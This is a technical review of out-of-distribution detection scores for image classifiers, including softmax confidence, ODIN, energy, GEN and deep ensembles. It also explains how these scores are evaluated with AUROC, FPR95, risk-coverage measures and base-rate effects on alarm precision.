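# Out-of-distribution scores compared: softmax confidence, deep ensembles, feature-space density, nearest neighbours and conformal prediction

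## What an out-of-distribution score is and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a model learned from. It matters because a model gives an answer even when it has no basis for one. An image classifier, for instance, assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, which usually has no entry for "none of these". In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that confidently labels a picture of a crab as "clapping", although none of its training images had to do with crabs.

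Detection methods add a second output to the model, an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is a single number for each input. A higher score means that the input looks less like the training data. The system's operator picks a threshold, accepts inputs that score below it and flags the rest. A typical threshold accepts 95% of a held-out set of ordinary inputs. The size of a score has no meaning by itself. Wang and colleagues point out that any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the evaluation unchanged, so a method that outputs distances can be evaluated directly against one that outputs probabilities.

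### Where in the network each score comes from

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) divides a classifier into an encoder and a linear head, which is enough to locate most methods within the network. The encoder is every layer except the last. It takes an image, which at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each is 150,528 numbers, and turns it into a vector of features. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the vector has 2,048 entries. The head multiplies the feature vector h by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. The result, z = Wh + b, contains one number per class, called a logit. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that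 add up to one. If a photograph of a dog gets a probability of 0.93 for "dog", the highest of any class, then 0.93 is its maximum softmax probability (MSP). A low MSP is the most basic signal that an input may be out of distribution.

A classifier's final layer can discard information when it converts features to logits. A ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting the logits. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers altered an image heavily while confining the change in its features to such directions. The altered image resembled no training image, but the classifier remained confident.

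Softmax also loses the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. But a score computed from the features alone doesn't use W, so it leaves out what the classifier learned about telling one class from another.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by where their evidence comes from: the classifier's outputs, its features, or a separate generative model, which learns the distribution of the data.

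| Family | Source of the score |
|---|---|
| MSP and ODIN | Softmax probabilities; ODIN also rescales the logits and slightly alters the input |
| Maximum logit and energy | Logits |
| Deep ensembles | Softmax probabilities from several separately trained networks |
| Mahalanobis distance and mixture densities | Features, compared with Gaussians fitted to the training features |
| Nearest neighbours | Features, compared with stored training features |
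| Generative densities | Pixels, or the latent vectors of a learned model |
| Conformal methods | Any of the scores above, ranked against a calibration set of held-out ordinary inputs |

Many of these scores are post-hoc, which means they work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Deep ensembles require several training runs, and a generative density usually requires a separate model.

Densities and distances are hard to estimate from raw pixels. Even a million training images leave a space of 150,528 dimensions almost empty, and moving a dog slightly to the left in an image changes most of the pixel values. Most methods therefore use features, which are fewer in number and which training has grouped roughly by class.

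### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution (ID) otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standardised benchmark for image classifiers, defines a distribution as OOD, roughly, if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. The paper's example is a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier. The definition applies to the image and its label together, so images of a new class are OOD even when they look much like images of the training classes.

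That example is a semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class absent from training. Another is a picture of an apple given to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. In a covariate shift, the class was in the training data but the input looks different, as with a blurred photograph of a dog or a medical image from a different scanner.

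Researchers disagree about how to label the blurred dog. Jaziri and colleagues label it by its source, which makes it OOD. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID because they think a classifier should still recognise it as a dog, and their "full-spectrum" tests penalise detectors that flag such images. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a survey of the same problem for data structured as networks, that the label depends on the detector's purpose. A known class from a new domain is ID for a detector of new classes and OOD for a detector of new domains. A detector that flags every blurred dog can therefore score very well on one benchmark and very badly on another.

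No choice of threshold can identify why an input is unusual, because a single score covers every kind of shift. Jaziri and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and plotted the scores of several kinds of shifted input. The scores for each kind were separate from those of the ID images but overlapped heavily with those of the other kinds. They also prove that, under mild conditions, different input distributions can produce the same distribution of scores. An operator can therefore use a score to detect unusual inputs, but generally not to decide whether to clean the camera or add a class.

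Benchmarks also divide their tests by difficulty into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. For ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they found it hard to separate near from far by what the images show, so they grouped the test datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the datasets were grouped.

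Other researchers define "near" and "far" differently. In *OpenOOD*, the benchmark's first version, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used "near" for changes of class alone and "far" for changes of both class and visual style. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the distance between datasets with CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into near, middle and far groups. Images of house numbers fell in the middle group for CIFAR classifiers and in the far group for a classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet. Nearness depends on the training dataset as well as the test dataset, and "far-OOD" results from different papers may not match.

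Even when the definition of out-of-distribution is clear, the images chosen as out-of-distribution examples can include some that are in-distribution, and a detector that correctly identifies those is counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet before using it as the out-of-distribution set for CIFAR-10, because the two datasets overlapped. Wang and colleagues found that the "bubbly" category of a popular texture dataset overlaps with ImageNet's class "bubble".

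### Shifted inputs, wrong predictions and shifted batches

Detecting a shifted input and detecting a wrong prediction are different tasks. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. An ape of a breed absent from training is a shifted input, but the classifier may still label it correctly. The classifier can also mistake an ordinary bear for an ape, which is an error without any shift. An input is certain to be both shifted and misclassified only when it belongs to neither class, as with a meerkat (near-OOD) or a house number (far-OOD), because every available answer is then wrong.

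Jaeger and colleagues object that most OOD research is presented as a way to catch the classifier's errors but tests whether a score can identify shifted data. This objection matters when the goal is to catch errors. A detector that rejects shifted images of apes that the classifier labels correctly does harm by that standard, but the usual OOD test rewards it. The objection matters less when the goal is to find novel data, or when there is no classifier whose errors could be counted, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that exception for anomaly detection. Good detection also doesn't make a model competent on new data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It makes few errors on the images it accepts, but it is of no use to the hospital with the new scanner.

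Detecting that a whole batch has shifted is another task. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared old and new collections of images with two-sample tests, which check whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. These tests lose power in high dimensions, so each image was first compressed, for example to 32 numbers or to a classifier's softmax output. Across the shifts tried on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, compression with a pretrained classifier worked best.

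One of those shifts removed some of the images of one class. The remaining images were all ordinary, so a score for single images could not detect the change in the batch. Conversely, Rabanser and colleagues state that their tests cannot decide whether any given sample is in or out of distribution. OOD scores are built to make that decision, and the standard benchmarks compare them on it.

### AUROC and FPR95

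The usual measure of a score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%.

Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD image scores higher in every pair except one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. This calculation uses no threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the same scores produce one false alarm (the ID image at 0.6) and one miss (the OOD image at 0.4).

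FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. This definition treats ID as the positive class, as Yang and colleagues did, so a wrongly accepted OOD input is a false positive. Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD as the positive class, and *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on graph data, does the same. Under their convention, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

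Switching conventions can change FPR95 drastically. For example, a detector might separate 90% of OOD inputs perfectly and give the other 10% the same score distribution as ID inputs. If it accepts 95% of ID inputs, it also accepts 95% of that 10%, so FPR95 is 9.5%. If it must instead catch 95% of OOD inputs, it has to flag half of that 10% and therefore half of all ID inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is 95% under both conventions. An FPR95 from a paper that does not state its convention is nearly unusable.

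The same method often does best on both AUROC and FPR95, but not always. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on nine kinds of artificial anomaly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. For eight of them, the same detector did best on both measures. For the ninth, the detector with the lower false-positive rate had the worse (lower) AUROC.

### Risk and coverage: AURC and AUGRC

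Unlike AUROC and FPR95, risk-coverage measures evaluate the score together with the classifier's accuracy. They come from selective classification, where a system may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. For example, if a system accepts 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

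Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC in 2022 as the main measure for failure detection. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the 2022 paper, shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors the system makes when it is most confident. For example, if ten predictions are ranked from most to least trusted and only the first is wrong, the selective risk runs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, and averages 0.29. If only the fifth is wrong, the average is 0.085.

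Traub and colleagues therefore divide the accepted errors by all inputs, rejected ones included, and call the result generalised risk (4% in the example of 1,000 inputs). Its average over coverage is the AUGRC. With ten predictions and one error, the AUGRC is 0.10 if the error comes first and 0.06 if it comes fifth, so the penalty now falls in even steps. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors it has a simple form:

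AUGRC = (1 − A) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

where a is the classifier's accuracy and A is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones. At 90% accuracy, a random score gives 0.050, a score with A = 0.9 gives 0.014, and a perfect score gives 0.005. Even a perfect score cannot reach zero, because at high coverage the system has to accept the classifier's mistakes.

In a comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a case where one method had a better AURC than another despite having a less accurate classifier and a worse ranking of errors. The difference came from a handful of confident mistakes on images whose labels turned out to be ambiguous or incorrect.

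Both measures count every accepted OOD input as an error under semantic shift, because no known class can be correct. Jaeger and colleagues advise excluding misclassified in-distribution images from that test so that the result reflects how well the score detects new classes.

### Why a good AUROC can still give a poor alarm

None of these measures states how many alarms will be genuine. That depends on how rare shifted inputs are.

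If 100 of 10,000 inputs have shifted, a detector that catches 70% of shifted inputs and falsely flags 5% of ordinary ones will raise 70 true alarms and, from the 9,900 ordinary inputs, 495 false ones. About one in eight alarms is genuine, and the detector misses 30 shifted inputs. Yet it is good by the usual standard, with an AUROC of about 94% if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and shifted inputs, 93% of alarms at the same threshold would be genuine.

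The general formula, which appears in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, is

share of genuine alarms = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of shifted inputs, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. When π is small, f dominates. In that study, at a prevalence of 1%, only 13% of the alarms from a combined detector would be genuine, against 57% for one of the single detectors, because the combination had a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high.

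With the same bell curves, raising the threshold to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% leaves about 50 false alarms, but the detector then catches only 34 of the 100 shifted inputs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a miss is.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a more severe case in surveillance video. It covers detectors of unusual events, a related task in which false alarms add up in the same way. Even on the dataset the detectors were calibrated for, a threshold that caught 90% of the anomalous frames produced a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames at ten frames a second.

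For rare shifts, *What Information Matters?* recommends the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) alongside AUROC, because precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. This advice is sound only if shifted inputs are about as common in the test set as they will be in use. AUPR changes with that proportion, so a figure from a half-and-half benchmark overstates performance on rare shifts, as the 93% above does.

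## Scores from the softmax output: MSP, ODIN, maximum logit and energy

The simplest out-of-distribution score uses only what a classifier already outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the probability of the top class,

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. The score itself is 1 − MSP. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and describes MSP as a baseline that is still hard to beat.

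With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MSP separated the test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the AUROC was 91%. However, MSP was very inaccurate as a literal probability. A classifier of handwritten digits assigned an average confidence of 91% to images of random noise. MSP still separated the noise from the digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits got even higher confidence.

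### What softmax leaves out

Because softmax only compares the known classes with each other, MSP cannot show whether any of them fits. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, write the softmax probability as the probability that the input is in-distribution and belongs to the top class, divided by the probability that it is in-distribution. For a strange image these might be 0.09 and 0.1, so the classifier outputs 0.9 even though both are low.

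MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (10, 6, 6) for one image and (4, 0, 0) for another. The top logit leads by 4 in both cases, so MSP is 1/(1 + 2e⁻⁴) = 0.965 for both, even though every logit is 6 lower for the second image.

Two other scores preserve the difference. The maximum-logit score is the largest logit with its sign reversed, here −10 and −4. The energy score is

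E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The log-sum-exp in the energy score is a smooth version of the maximum. It always exceeds the largest logit, but by no more than the logarithm of the number of classes (1.1 for three classes, 6.9 for 1,000). It equals 10.04 for the first image and 4.04 for the second, so the second has the higher energy and looks more out-of-distribution.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how the three scores are related:

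log MSP = maximum logit − log-sum-exp

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD images. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

Across six OOD datasets, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on textures (from 88.5% to 85.2%) and slightly on house numbers. Energy therefore helped much more around the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images than over the whole range of thresholds.

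Liu and colleagues also argue that energy follows the density of the training data. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, gives that claim limited support. It is the negative log of the softmax probability of the correct class, so adding a constant to all of an image's logits does not change it, and nothing in the loss fixes their overall level. Each step of ordinary gradient descent also changes the final layer's weights by amounts that cancel out across the classes. The average logit therefore tends to stay nearly the same from one image to the next, and a pair like (10, 6, 6) and (4, 0, 0) is idealised. In practice, the maximum logit mostly measures the top class's lead over the average class, while MSP depends almost entirely on its lead over its closest rivals.

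### Many similar classes

The difference matters when classes resemble each other. Suppose a ten-class classifier, given an image of an ordinary dog, produces a logit of 9 for "dog", 7 for "cat" and −2 for each of the other eight classes. For an unfamiliar object, it produces 4.5 for one class and −0.5 for each of the other nine. MSP is 0.88 for the dog and 0.94 for the unfamiliar object, so it wrongly ranks the dog as more likely to be out-of-distribution. The maximum logits, 9 and 4.5, rank the two inputs correctly.

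A classifier with 1,000 classes has many pairs of similar classes, so MSP can be low on an ordinary image simply because its exact class is hard to determine. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for this reason. For an ImageNet classifier, replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% on textures and from 79% to 83% on scenes. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are fairly distinct, the average gain was 0.14 points.

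The largest gain was for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, whose average AUROC rose from 76% to 86%. Much of that increase came from tests on computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types absent from training, a harder and more realistic test, it rose from 61% to 64%.

The maximum logit also works when an image can have several labels, such as a street scene with both a car and a dog. Softmax is a poor fit there because its probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one label lowers that of the others. On one such dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying softmax to the logits lowered the AUROC by 19.6 points.

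### Using the other classes: entropy and GEN

Shannon entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, uses the probabilities of all classes, whereas MSP and the maximum logit take only the top class's value. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. The 2025 comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier includes several related measures, such as collision entropy, −log Σ pₖ². All of these are computed from softmax probabilities, which are identical for the logits (10, 6, 6) and (4, 0, 0), so none can distinguish the two.

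Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, introduced a generalised entropy that is more sensitive to small departures from certainty:

GEN(x) = Σ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ, summed over the M most probable classes

GEN uses γ = 0.1 and M = 100 for ImageNet. With two classes, raising the top probability from 0.99 to 0.999 changes MSP by only 0.009 but lowers GEN from 1.26 to 1.00. Because of this sensitivity, the sum must be limited to the M most probable classes. A class with a probability of one in a million still adds 0.25, so hundreds of meaningless tail probabilities could outweigh the rest.

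Liu, Lochman and Zach compared these scores on six ImageNet classifiers and four OOD datasets. GEN had a higher average AUROC than MSP, the maximum logit and energy on five of the classifiers, and was within 0.6 points of the best score on the sixth. Energy was far less consistent, beating MSP by 94.9% to 89.3% on the vision transformer ViT but losing by 71.3% to 78.0% on ResNet-50-D. A score that keeps the size of the logits is therefore not always better, and an operator should test it on the network in use.

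*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the maximum logit with several of the next-largest logits and chooses how many to use for each model. The paper reports an FPR95 on ImageNet-1K 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone.

### ODIN step by step

ODIN keeps the softmax probability but changes both the softmax and the image. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, compute it as follows:

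1. Run the image x through the network, divide every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, and apply softmax. Call the highest probability S(x; T). T is usually 1,000.
2. Compute the gradient of log S with respect to the image. It has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of the entry is the direction in which a small change to that value raises S.
3. Shift every pixel value by a small amount ε in that direction: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
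4. Run the altered image x̃ through the network and compute S(x̃; T). A low value signals OOD.

A typical ε is 0.0014 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This is about a third of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the alteration is invisible. The classifier's label still comes from the original image, so accuracy does not change.

A high temperature reduces the influence of close rivals. Liang and colleagues show that, as T grows, ranking images by S becomes the same as ranking them by the top logit's average lead over the other classes. In the ten-class example, the dog's average lead is 10 and the unfamiliar object's is 5. At T = 1,000, their probabilities are 0.1009 and 0.1005, both barely above one in ten but now in the right order. The benefit levels off above about T = 100. However, no temperature separates (10, 6, 6) from (4, 0, 0).

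The perturbation relies on a different property. For a small ε,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ log S(x; T)‖₁

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An image with a larger gradient gains more confidence from the same ε. Liang and colleagues found that ID images usually had larger gradients than OOD images with the same softmax score, so the perturbation widened the gap between them. This is an observation about the networks they tested, and they do not prove that it must hold for others. When ε is too large the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

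ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each image, roughly three times the computation of MSP. It also needs the network's gradients, so an operator who can access only a model's outputs cannot use it.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with cropped images from Tiny ImageNet, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) later tested ODIN's two parts, temperature scaling and input perturbation, separately. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the AUROC was 93.9% for MSP, 95.1% with temperature alone, 96.8% with the perturbation alone and 96.4% with both. On chest X-rays, the perturbation alone raised the AUROC from 67.8% to 84.1%, while temperature alone left it unchanged.

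The X-ray result is weak evidence about temperature in general, because that classifier had only two classes. With two classes, MSP depends only on the difference between the two logits, so dividing the logits by T cannot change how the images rank. Temperature was still useful for setting a threshold, because nearly every X-ray had a confidence close to one after the perturbation, and a temperature of 5 spread the values out again.

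### Tuning on out-of-distribution samples

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD test dataset. They set aside 1,000 of its images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those images. They then reported results on the rest of the dataset. A detector in use doesn't have this advantage, because its operator rarely has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive later.

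However, the ODIN paper also reports results from tuning on one OOD dataset and testing on another. For one CIFAR-10 network, most choices of tuning dataset gave identical results. The exception was a set of cropped scene photographs, which raised FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the 40.7% for MSP.

This evidence covers only far-OOD images. A near-OOD test used classifiers trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, with the other 20 as OOD data. For all three networks, the best temperature on those 20 classes was 1, which means no temperature scaling, while for the other photographic datasets it was 1,000. An operator who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can't choose the temperature in advance.

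Hsu and colleagues removed the need for OOD samples by fixing T at 1,000 and choosing the ε that most increased the average score of held-out ID images. With CIFAR-10 as ID and resized Tiny ImageNet images as OOD, their version had an FPR95 of 48.1%, against 7.6% for the tuned version and 52.6% for plain MSP. The comparison with tuned ODIN isn't exact, because its figures come from an earlier paper, though that paper used the same network design. The untuned version was worse on four of the six pairs of datasets and better on the other two, both of which had CIFAR-100 as ID.

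Zhang and colleagues argue that tuning on test data often makes results overoptimistic. Their benchmark tunes each method on a separate OOD validation set that shares no classes with the test sets. With this tuning, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.9%, below the 88.0% for MSP. They also excluded the resized Tiny ImageNet and scene images that Liang and colleagues had used, because resizing left visible artefacts that make detection trivial. Some of ODIN's early success may therefore be due to artefacts in the test images.

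A milder form of the problem affects methods with few settings. Liu, Lochman and Zach examined the effect of γ and M on the same OOD datasets they used to report GEN's results. They acknowledge that this practice is unsuitable for real applications, so they also tested GEN on two datasets they had not used before. It still outperformed the other post-hoc scores, but by only about 1%. MSP, the maximum logit and energy at T = 1 avoid the problem because they have no settings to tune.

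### Where softmax confidence works well

Softmax scores are a natural choice for detecting wrong predictions. An image that falls between two classes is easy to misclassify, and it also has a low MSP because those classes share the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 93% for telling wrong predictions from right ones on CIFAR-10, and 87% on CIFAR-100.

Energy and the maximum logit lose some of this information. In the ten-class example, the softmax output gives "cat" a probability of about 12%, which is a good reason to distrust the label "dog" but weak evidence that the picture is out-of-distribution. A second strong logit even lowers the energy score, making the image look more in-distribution. The choice between MSP and a logit score therefore depends partly on whether the operator wants to catch mistakes or new kinds of input.

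MSP also does comparatively well on near-OOD images. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object and tested it on photographs of 172 other kinds. MSP had an AUROC of 75.1%, ahead of untuned ODIN at 69.9%, but it would still rank a new-class photograph as more familiar than a known-class one in about a quarter of random pairs. On quick line drawings of the original 173 kinds, where the visual style changed but the classes didn't, ODIN was far ahead, at 96.4% to 78.8%.

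### Where it fails

No score computed from a classifier's outputs can separate two images that the classifier responds to in the same way. Liang and colleagues give the example of a red pepper, which was absent from training, and an apple, which was a training class. The images share features such as colour and shape, and the network's outputs for them were nearly the same. In their test, which used 80 classes as ID and 20 as OOD, ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

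Confidence can also be high for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type that replaces negative activations with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays inside one region, where each logit changes linearly with α. If there are two logits, equal to 2α and α, the gap between them is α, and the top probability is 0.99995 at α = 10.

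Under a very mild condition, softmax confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. Temperature scaling only delays this, because the gap between the top logit and the others eventually becomes large relative to any fixed T, and ODIN's perturbation raises confidence further. The maximum logit and energy don't help either when the top logit keeps growing, because a larger logit makes the input score as more in-distribution.

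Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have upper and lower limits. They still trained classifiers to have low confidence on noise images, which also lowered confidence on images from unrelated datasets. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability provably dominates far from the training data. Both methods change how the network is built or trained, so they lack the convenience of a post-hoc score.

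Overconfidence on far-OOD images also varies between training runs. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy detected house numbers using MSP with an average AUROC of 88.2%, but the standard deviation was 3.2 points between runs that differed only in random seed. In some runs the classifier labelled the digits with high confidence. The paper's alternative loss raised the average to 94.3% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 points, but it improved detection of near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 by only about one point. An operator who cannot change the loss can average the softmax outputs of several networks to depend less on any single run.

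## Deep ensembles: averaged predictions and disagreement

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately on the same data. Averaging their predictions makes an OOD score depend less on the randomness of a single training run. Many researchers have also used the amount of disagreement between the networks' predictions as an OOD score.

### Training and combining the networks

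Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the standard recipe:

1. Choose a network design and a number of networks, M. The default is five.
2. Give each network different random starting weights, and train it on the full dataset with the examples in a different random order.
3. Run every network on the new input and average the softmax probabilities: p̄(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y|x).

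The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average probability. Its MSP and entropy scores use the same formulas as for a single network, with p̄ in place of the softmax output.

Suppose five CIFAR-10 classifiers each assign 98% probability to one class for a picture of a house number. If two predict "truck", two predict "ship" and one predicts "bird", the highest average probability is only about 39%. Each network alone would have accepted the picture with high confidence, but the ensemble's MSP is low enough to flag it.

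Older ensembles, such as random forests, often get their variety from the data. Each model trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made ensembles of neural networks worse. Random starting weights and shuffled data gave enough variety, so every network could train on the full dataset. Their method also had an optional step, training on images altered slightly to raise the loss, but its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

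They tested a digit classifier on letters, a house-number classifier on CIFAR-10 and a dog classifier on other ImageNet photographs. In each case, adding networks made the predictions on unfamiliar images less confident. They showed this with histograms of entropy and confidence and did not report AUROC, so the experiments do not measure how well a threshold would separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

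### Splitting entropy into individual doubt and disagreement

An averaged prediction can be uncertain because each network is unsure or because confident networks contradict each other. The entropy of the average, H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ, splits exactly into these two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The first term on the right is the mean entropy of the members, which measures their individual doubt. The second, I, is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of network. It measures disagreement, and can also be written as

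I = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄), where KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = Σₖ pₘₖ log(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ)

The KL divergence measures how far one network's probabilities are from the average, so mutual information is zero only when all networks give the same probabilities. Researchers often call the first part aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) and the second part epistemic uncertainty (the model's lack of knowledge).

With two classes and natural logarithms, three inputs show how the parts behave:

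| Members' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All at 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half at 99/1, half at 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All at 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two inputs have the same entropy because their averaged predictions are both 50/50. Their mutual information differs, but the first input has the same mutual information as the third.

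The third result is correct for an ordinary image. But if the image is out-of-distribution, the ensemble has failed, and adding networks that respond the same way would not help. The members share their data and design, so they can all learn to rely on the same misleading feature. In the test on letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the strongest agreement on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks used in place of engineering simulations, attributes such failures to the lack of any explicit comparison with the training inputs. Disagreement therefore reveals an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to it differently.

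### Disagreement on ImageNet photographs

The usual argument for mutual information is that training constrains the networks near the training data but leaves them free to differ elsewhere. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the evidence for this tends to come from low-dimensional toy data. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and tested the networks on nine OOD datasets.

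| Score | Networks | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | FPR95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entropy | 1 | 86.0% | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Energy | 1 | 88.6% | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Entropy of the average | 5 | 88.2% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Mean member entropy | 5 | 88.1% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Mean energy | 5 | 90.2% | 43.4% | 40.1% |

On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, the FPR95 for mutual information from five networks was 31 percentage points worse than for the entropy of a single network. The paper reports a gap of 30 to 40 points on some datasets. It does not state its FPR95 convention, so these values can be compared only with each other.

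Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure to the individual networks' tendency to make uncertain predictions on OOD images, which limits how strongly those predictions can disagree. In the decomposition, the entropy of the average prediction cannot exceed log K for K classes, so mutual information cannot exceed log K minus the mean member entropy.

Suppose ten networks classify images into two classes. If half of them give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 80/20 and the other half give it 20/80, mutual information is only 0.193. If eight give an ordinary image 99/1 and the other two give it 1/99, mutual information is 0.453. The score then ranks the ordinary image as much more unusual, because two overconfident mistakes raise mutual information more than an even split between less confident networks.

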